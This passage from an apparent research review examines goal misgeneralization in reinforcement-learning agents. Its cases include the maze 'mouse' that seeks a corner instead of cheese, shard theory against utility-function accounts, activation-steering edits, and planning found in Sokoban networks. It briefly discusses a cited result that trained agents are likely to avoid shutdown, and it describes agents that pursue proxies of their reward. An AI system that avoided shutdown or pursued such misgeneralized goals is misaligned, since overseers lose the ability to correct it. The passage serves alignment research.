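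The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner has the best statistical support, but it does not distinguish shard theory from its rivals either. Any account in which a learned behaviour weakens as the situation becomes less familiar would predict it. Mini and colleagues noted that recent predictors had expected the network not to have a single misgeneralized goal. These predictors were a handful of forum readers answering a questionnaire whose title named shard theory, so their answers are a poor sample of what the theory's critics believed. The answers still show that one could expect the main behavioural result without the theory.

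Turner's case for shard theory rests partly on its usefulness in suggesting experiments. He wrote that he would not have tried the project or its edits without the theory, and that he had not yet worked out how much credit it deserved. A theory can be useful in this way even when the results fit its rivals equally well.

### A mouse with a utility function

The simplest rival account treats the mouse as a discounting agent with fixed values for the cheese and the corner. Grietzer and Turner argued that an effect of straight-line distance would rule this account out. They thought it was clear that no reasonable utility function describes the mouse perfectly, and asked which kind of description approximates it best.

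They then built a more sophisticated rival account of their own. In it, the agent receives some value on every turn, and more the closer it is to the top right. It receives a constant extra amount when it is on the same square as the cheese. The agent discounts future value and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game.

Write u(d) for the value of one turn at distance d from the top-right square, c for the bonus from the cheese, and γ for the discount per step. If the cheese is a steps from the fork and the corner is b steps away, and if one ignores what the agent collects on the way, it compares

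γ^a · (u(d) + c) with γ^b · u(0)

Grietzer and Turner did not specify a formula for u. If u(d) = 1/(1 + d), c = 0.65 and γ = 0.95, for example, a corner ten steps from the fork is worth 0.60. Cheese five steps from the fork and six squares from the corner is worth 0.61, so the agent takes it. Moving the cheese to twelve squares from the corner lowers its value to 0.56, and moving it to nine steps from the fork instead lowers its value to 0.50. In both cases the agent goes to the corner. A single fixed utility function therefore produces the two best-supported effects, those of corner distance and step distance.

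The argument depends on the agent not knowing that the game ends at the cheese. An agent that knew this would also know that reaching the cheese meant giving up every later turn near the corner. With the discount of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used in training, a constant value on every turn forever is worth 1,000 times its value on one turn, so such an agent would avoid the cheese unless the bonus were enormous.

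Grietzer and Turner were somewhat sceptical that a model of this kind would pass a numerical test, but said it deserved a fair try. No one seems to have reported fitting one. A possible difficulty is that the training discount hardly penalizes twenty extra steps, so the model needs either much steeper discounting or choices that are already nearly balanced.

However, the utility-function account predicts one result better than the team's own reasoning did. It implies that a distant corner is worth less at the fork, so the fourth distance should have the sign that the team found but had not expected. If edits to the maze showed that this effect is real, it would be evidence for the utility function.

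### Whether the mouse changes its mind

Grietzer and Turner also weakly suspected that the mouse's priorities in a given maze shift as it moves, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. An agent with fixed values and a constant discount per step is not dynamically inconsistent. Each step it takes from the fork toward the cheese brings the cheese one step nearer and leaves the corner one step farther away, so the value of the cheese relative to the corner grows by a factor of 1/γ² (about 11% at γ = 0.95). An agent that prefers the cheese at the fork therefore prefers it more with each step toward it.

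A mouse that responds to straight-line distance could behave differently. If the path to the cheese first leads away from it, the first few steps increase that distance and weaken the cheese's pull, so the mouse might turn back toward the corner.

The regression cannot detect this, because it describes one choice per maze. Grietzer and Turner point out that the arrow maps can, since they show the mouse's tendencies at every square. The relevant pattern would be a path to the cheese on which the arrows first point toward the cheese and then, further along, point back. Mini and colleagues show a maze in which a mouse three squares north of the cheese heads for the top right. This does not require a change of mind, because a fixed utility function also has a point on the path between the corner and the cheese where the preference switches. Only a second switch would be evidence against a fixed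 utility function, and the team gives no count of second switches.

Their other reason for preferring shards was simplicity. They expected that even if the mouse's priorities never shift, a utility function would need a strange mixture of maze properties to match its choices, and that a description using several influences would be shorter. Much of that strangeness comes from the doubtful effect of straight-line distance. Without that effect, the cleverer utility function needs only a discount, a bonus for cheese and a rule for how value falls with distance from the corner, so its description is no longer than the three-distance regression.

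### Whether training selects for reward

Turner made a different argument against describing reinforcement learning as a search for the policy that earns the most reward. On this view, a network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings toward some solutions over others) only break ties between equally rewarding policies. In a comment on the first post by Mini and colleagues, he argued that someone who held this view should expect a 5×5 mouse to always go to the cheese, because going to the corner often earns nothing. The actual mouse does not reliably go to the cheese or to the corner.

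Turner also rejected the usual summary, that the network learned the goal of going to the top-right 5×5 squares, which leaves out what the mouse does once it gets there. In a large maze that region has about fifteen open squares, and a direct walk to the corner may cross only five of them. A mouse that did nothing else would often miss the cheese, so going to the region does not maximize training reward. Turner accepted that "go to the corner" maximizes reward in 1×1 training. He concluded that the 5×5 network had learned several goals, active in different situations, and that not all of them would maximize reward on their own. He said the result falsified the "extremely confident" versions of the selection view.

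Another forum user asked in reply whether anyone holds that view. This user argued that if reward came first and biases only broke ties, training would almost always produce a network that memorized its data, which nobody expects, so biases plainly do more than that.

Turner's argument has a further weakness, because selection for reward constrains behaviour only in training. The 5×5 mouse reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, so its policy as a whole earned about as much reward as any policy could. It never met cheese at the bottom left of a large maze in training, so its behaviour there was free to vary. One respondent to the questionnaire expected a mouse in a large maze to go to the top-right region and then look for the cheese, with some internal trigger for the switch. That policy would earn nearly all the training reward, and its aim depends on context, so on this point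 the selection view and shard theory allow much the same behaviour.

A more careful version of the selection view appeared a month later. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, defined the training-compatible goal set. It contains every reward function R under which the trained agent's moves in training were optimal:

G = { R : in every training situation s, the agent's move in s is optimal under R }

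They assumed that the agent learns a goal from this set, and proved from that assumption that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Krakovna's forum version also assumed, for simplicity, that training picks the goal from the set at random.

Turner objected that this gives almost no probability to what the maze network did. Most reward functions in the set have nothing to do with cheese or the top right in new mazes. One, for example, agrees with the cheese reward in training but rewards only standing on the bottom-left square in all other mazes. Turner's own forecast had given the observed behaviour a high probability.

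Krakovna agreed that the set alone does not predict how a network will behave in new situations, but said her result needed only the tendency to avoid shutdown. Another participant pointed out that the mouse could still be acting optimally for some reward function. Turner accepted that one can nearly always find such a function afterwards, but said this does not help to forecast behaviour.

Turner is right about the random draw, but that is a weak rival account. Langosco and colleagues already expected networks to favour proxies with simple features, and the cheese and the corner are two obvious candidates. If the selection view includes this preference, its prediction for the maze comes close to Turner's.

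### What the evidence can tell apart

The maze results count most clearly against the view that the network's only goal is one simple location. A mouse that wanted only the cheese would not pass it by so often unless it failed to detect it, and the channel recordings make poor detection in the early layers unlikely. Nor would a mouse detour for cheese if it wanted only the corner. The results count much less against a single utility function with terms for both cheese and corner, because the effect that was supposed to exclude it is in doubt and nobody has tested the more sophisticated version against the data.

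Shard theory is even harder to separate from other accounts in which training leaves a network with several heuristics. All of them allow the mouse's behaviour to depend on context, and nearly all allow influences that weaken far from the training region. A critic in the discussion of Krakovna's paper thought that shards might even be subagents with their own utility functions, which would make two of the rivals compatible. The behavioural results therefore probably give a likelihood ratio close to 1 between shard theory and these accounts.

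One question in the questionnaire comes closer to separating them. It asked whether the network's goals are roughly disjoint from its skills, so that one could change where the mouse is trying to go without damaging its ability to solve mazes. This should be possible if the network's influences form distinct bundles, but mostly not if they are a tangle of local rules. The five answers were 12%, 25%, 30%, 60% and 80%. Retargeting and the cheese subtraction look like successes, since the edited mouse still finds its way through the maze. But respondent D, who answered 12%, had excluded edits that only change where the network perceives the cheese, and these two edits seem to do little more than that.

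## Whether other trained agents show the same structure

All the findings about the mouse come from a single family of networks with the same architecture, trained on the same game. If shard theory describes trained agents in general, similar influences should appear in agents with other tasks and designs. Researchers have since examined several such agents, with mixed results.

### Three keys and a gem

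The agent most similar to the mouse plays Heist, the Procgen game with coloured keys. It comes from a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock. To reach a gem, the agent has to pick up a blue key, a green key and a red key, always in that order, and open the matching locks. Its network is a cut-down IMPALA design with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. It trained with PPO for about 800 million steps, four times as many as the mouse. It trained on an unlimited supply of new levels, because the small network did not learn a successful policy from the usual few hundred fixed ones.

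The author first looked for channels equivalent to the cheese-tracking ones. The agent walked toward an object at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze. At every step, the author swapped in each of the three keys and the gem, and compared each channel's average activation. In the later convolutional layers, no channel responded to only one object. The same channels responded to all four at consistently different strengths, so the network represents the target's identity by activation strength.

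The four averages also rose and fell together along the walk, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four pictures at each step differ only in one small object, so their averages over the whole maze would move together in almost any network.

To test whether strength controls the choice of target, the author built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of trials. The author then added the same number to every activation in a layer. The table shows some of the results for the last convolutional layer (conv4a) and an early one (conv2a).

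| Layer | Number added | Object the agent went for | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem | 12% |

The best result for the gem, 50%, came from the first layer. The agent could still find its way around after these edits, and they worked far better than the author's attempts with the kind of steering vectors that Mini and colleagues used. But the red key needs a negative value in one layer and a positive value in the other, and the author says it is hard to predict which value will produce which target.

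The author proposes that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around it rise to nearly zero. In one conv4a channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive number everywhere would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. This fits the switch to the green key, but the author could not explain why adding a negative number leads the agent to the red one.

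A second experiment supports the idea more directly. The author set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the author shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided an arm with zeroed activations, whichever object was there, so the negative values mark places rather than particular keys. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough for this effect.

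### One mechanism for several targets

The network trained on Heist seems to use a single procedure for reaching a target, plus a signal that selects the target. In the simplest shard account, each key would instead have its own bundle of circuits, and the stage of the game would determine which bundle was active. The network's choices depend on context, as shard theory expects, but disabling the shared channels would weaken its pursuit of all four objects at once.

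The channels might also only appear to be shared, since a network can represent several unrelated things in each channel and distinguish them only by combinations of channels. To check this, the author trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, because their features are often easier to interpret than the original channels. The autoencoders had four times as many features as the layer had channels. The agent played about as well with the reconstructed activations as with the originals. No feature was specific to one kind of object, and the features showed the same graded strengths as the channels.

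This is good evidence against a simple hidden code, but the autoencoders processed each grid cell separately, so they could not find a feature that consists of a pattern across several cells. In the network's first layer, five dedicated channels detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem, so the network starts with separate detectors and merges them later.

The maze network seems to do this in a different order. Trim and Grayston inspected networks from its family by eye and found first-layer channels that respond to walls, paths and corners, but none that clearly respond to the mouse or the cheese. In a convolution in the next IMPALA block, several channels marked the area around the mouse, but none marked the cheese. They suggested that the network might not respond to the cheese at this stage, or that the picture might be too coarse there to show it.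 The second explanation fits better, at least for the 5×5 network, because its cheese-tracking channels appear at the end of a residual block in that same IMPALA block.

The difference between the two games may also explain why only the maze network has channels for one target. Cheese was the only thing the mouse ever had to reach, so a channel that follows the cheese could just as well track "the object to go to", and a game with one kind of object gives no way to tell which. If it tracks the object to go to, the Heist and maze networks are more alike than they look, and the term "cheese-tracking" is more specific than the evidence supports.

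### Edits outside the normal range

The Heist thesis also tests the kind of edit that Mini and colleagues used for retargeting, which sets one spot in one channel to a chosen value. Different values in the same channel sent the agent to different objects, but most of the successful values lay beyond the 99.9th percentile of what the channel normally produces. The thesis warns that such edits may exploit structure in the weights without reproducing anything the network does in normal play. It raises similar doubts about adding a number to a whole layer, and gives more weight to setting regions to zero, because the network often produces zeros itself.

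The same warning applies to the +5.5 edit in channel 55. The edit shows that the later layers can send the mouse to a marked square, but it is poor evidence of how strongly they respond to an ordinary cheese signal. This is less of a concern for resampling and the milder edit of +1.0 in all eleven channels.

The same caution applies when the edit fails. The mouse often ignores a +5.5 signal far from its usual route, but the later layers may be responding abnormally to an abnormal value, so these failures don't establish that even a very strong cheese signal can't attract the mouse there. To check, an experimenter could vary the value in channel 55 within its normal range and see whether the mouse's probability of turning toward the marked square rises smoothly.

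### The DreamerV3 dispute

A commenter on the April 2023 statistics post argued that the maze network was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents, and asked whether a larger network with a different architecture could learn an explicit path-finding algorithm. Turner thought this was basically ruled out unless the architecture changed quite a bit, because search is very awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks. He also disagreed that the network was weak, since it got the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer.

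The commenter then proposed a test with DreamerV3. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the 2023 paper that introduced it, describes a general reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model of its environment (the world model), a critic and an actor. The algorithm did well on over 150 tasks with the same settings, and it was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. The actor chooses moves from the world model's internal state, which carries memory from one step to the next, but it does not search through possible futures while it plays.

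The two disagreed about how often such an agent, trained the same way as the mouse, would get the cheese in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. In the March analysis, the mouse got it 69% of the time.

| Share of test mazes in which the agent gets the cheese | Commenter | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Above 69% | expected this | would not be surprised |
| Above 90% | 50% | would be somewhat surprised |
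| Above 99% | 20% | would be very surprised |

Turner gave no numerical odds. He had read only a few figures of the DreamerV3 paper and offered to study the algorithm if the commenter wanted to bet. If "somewhat surprised" means a probability of about 20%, a result above 90% would favour the commenter's view by 2.5 to 1, and a result below 90% would favour Turner's by 1.6 to 1. Neither result would settle much. Even the commenter thought a near-perfect cheese-finder was unlikely.

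Despite their disagreement, Turner and the commenter both expected that cheese vectors and retargeting would probably work in the new agent, although Turner assumed that its policy would have the same convolutional architecture. The commenter expected the three-distance statistics mostly not to replicate, because if an agent nearly always gets the cheese, there is little variation in the outcome for distances to predict.

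The bet reflected a broader disagreement. The commenter predicted that as agents improve, possibly before they reach human level, describing them as choosing actions for their consequences would become simpler and more accurate than shard theory. Turner replied that agents made of shards can also act on modelled consequences, but he doubted that they run a neat search for whatever maximizes one objective that stays fixed across situations. He added that the most capable systems of the time, large language models, often used PPO or a variant of it, so the DreamerV3 result would not matter much for shard theory as applied to them. The test would therefore settle less of the disagreement than it first appears, and no one seems to have run it.

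### Slightly more varied training

The commenter also predicted that a small change to the training mazes would produce a pure cheese-finder. For example, they expected an agent trained with cheese in either the top-right or the bottom-right 5×5 squares to get the cheese in well over 69% of test mazes. Turner expected the mixed behaviour to persist under many slight changes, and pointed to the networks trained with cheese in other regions, including the 15×15 mouse, which still sometimes misses the cheese.

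*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* comes closest to testing this. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the cheese was outside its usual corner, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents kept going to the corner until the share reached about 10%. In a second game, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and agents can learn to seek the dish instead. There, moving the cheese off the dish in 1% of levels was enough to prevent this.

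Whether this supports the commenter depends on how much variation counts as slight. Moving the cheese in one training maze in a hundred did not fix the corner-seeking, but moving it in one in ten largely did. *Minimax Regret* also tested agents on 122 cheese positions in a single maze layout, and agents trained on a larger share of varied levels succeeded at more of the positions. Mixed behaviour therefore occurs across a range of training conditions, which counts against the commenter's claim that it is fragile, but a moderate amount of the right variety can move an agent out of that range.

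The kind of variety in training seems to matter at least as much as the amount. The cheese was always near the corner in the mouse's training mazes, though usually not exactly in it, and the mouse still learned to favour the corner. The *Minimax Regret* agents saw cheese elsewhere in the maze much less often, but having it there in 10% of mazes was enough to prevent that preference. The comparison is loose, because those agents received a simple grid of symbols instead of a picture.

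Training methods that look for the agent's failures need even less variety. With 1% of levels varied, every such method tested in the corner maze avoided the problem. The most advanced one, which used a computed best score for each level, avoided it even with one varied level in 100,000. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) used the original Procgen maze with training regions from 1×1 to 10×10, and reports that correct behaviour becomes more likely as the region grows.

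Brown and Young provide evidence on whether mixed preferences are orderly. Their score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If an agent prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each score difference is 1, so the model predicts that it will prefer A to C 88% of the time. These scores predict held-out pairs with high accuracy, so one fixed ranking of objects describes each agent fairly well.

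This result does not rule out influences that depend on context, although it seems to favour a fixed utility function. Each preference is a share of 100 random mazes, so any effect of distance averages out. An agent that always went to the nearer of two equally familiar objects would look indifferent between them. These agents' choices could therefore depend on distance, as the mouse's do, without this analysis showing it.

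The agents also generalized by shape more than by colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found. Object size may explain the difference. A Procgen maze square is too small in the picture to show much shape, while Brown and Young drew an 8×8 maze in a picture of 128×128 pixels. If so, what an agent comes to value depends partly on what it can see clearly, and we could not predict it from the agent's reward history alone.

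### Agents that plan

Networks that play Sokoban contrast most strongly with the mouse. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its behavior. The researchers looked for evidence of all three in a recurrent convolutional network, which passes information from one step to the next and runs its calculation three times before each move.

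Probes recovered the agent's intended routes from its activations. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the recovered routes became more accurate with each extra round of calculation. In some levels, the agent dropped a blocked route and formed another.

Edits to these plans made the agent walk the longer of two routes in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with roughly 30% for random edits of the same size. Edits meant to make the agent push a box the long way succeeded less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

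They also followed the agent through the first 50 million steps of training, saving a copy every million steps. The copies whose activations carried clearer plans also improved more when given extra computation before acting. The mouse lacks this kind of evidence from across training, although the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how a similar network builds its plans. Filters first mark a few squares next to each box and target. Other filters extend these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the two ends meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so a different path can form. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers disabled the connections behind this competition,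 both paths remained active.

The network had trained only on 10×10 boards. Because the researchers understood its filters, they could get it to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the weights of the path-extending filters by 1.4. Nobody has described the maze network's route-finding in enough detail to attempt a similar edit.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. But its goal isn't exactly the reward. Training subtracted 0.1 for every step, yet the strength of a path in the network does not depend on its length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. So even an agent that plans can have a preference that comes from its mechanism and only approximates the reward.

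Planning is compatible with shard theory, which describes an older child who makes plans and whose shards bid for them. The competition between plans in the Sokoban network looks like this bidding, but the plans are different ways of solving one puzzle. It would resemble competition between shards more closely if the plans served different aims.

### Architecture or task

Architecture may explain the difference. The Sokoban networks have memory and can extend a plan over many moves, while the maze network starts its calculation over at each move. Turner's remark about search in convolutional networks supports this explanation. But *Interpreting Emergent Planning* also reports evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built as a residual network, without recurrent memory. The maze network is also made of residual blocks, so its type of architecture does not by itself prevent planning.

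The other possible explanation is the task. In Sokoban, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. In the maze, walking into a dead end ten squares deep and back out takes twenty steps, which lowers the value of the cheese by only about 2% at a discount of 0.999 per step. The cheese was also in a predictable part of the maze. A set of rough rules could get nearly all the reward, so training put little pressure on the network to learn anything better.

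An agent with a very different design also seems to rely on reflexes. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studied a 5-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers concluded that the agent has goal-dependent reflexes, which an experimenter can partly redirect, but no long-range goal reasoning that can be redirected in the same way.

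The researchers first trained probes to find the agent's intermediate goals. *Searching for Goals*, an account of the same project, reports that the probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes, because the situation and the agent's inventory often make the best next action obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. Changing a small subset of the weights worked better, because those weights determined which rewards the agent sought.

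The Craftax agent suggests that influences like the mouse's can also arise outside convolutional networks, and the Sokoban agents show that reinforcement learning does not always produce them. The evidence fits the view that agents learn rules tied to the immediate situation when such rules earn enough reward, and otherwise learn to plan. If so, the mouse would be representative of agents whose tasks tolerate mistakes, but a poor guide to agents whose mistakes have serious consequences. This view rests on a handful of agents that differ in many ways, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning* leaves open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

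A cleaner comparison would vary the task and the network separately. Researchers could train the maze network's architecture on mazes in which a wrong turn ends the episode, and the recurrent Sokoban architecture on the original cheese mazes. If the first agent learned to plan and the second learned a mixture of cheese-seeking and corner-seeking, the task would explain the mouse's behaviour. If the recurrent agent instead planned a route to the cheese wherever it was, the mouse's architecture would explain its mixed tendencies better than shard theory's account of reward.
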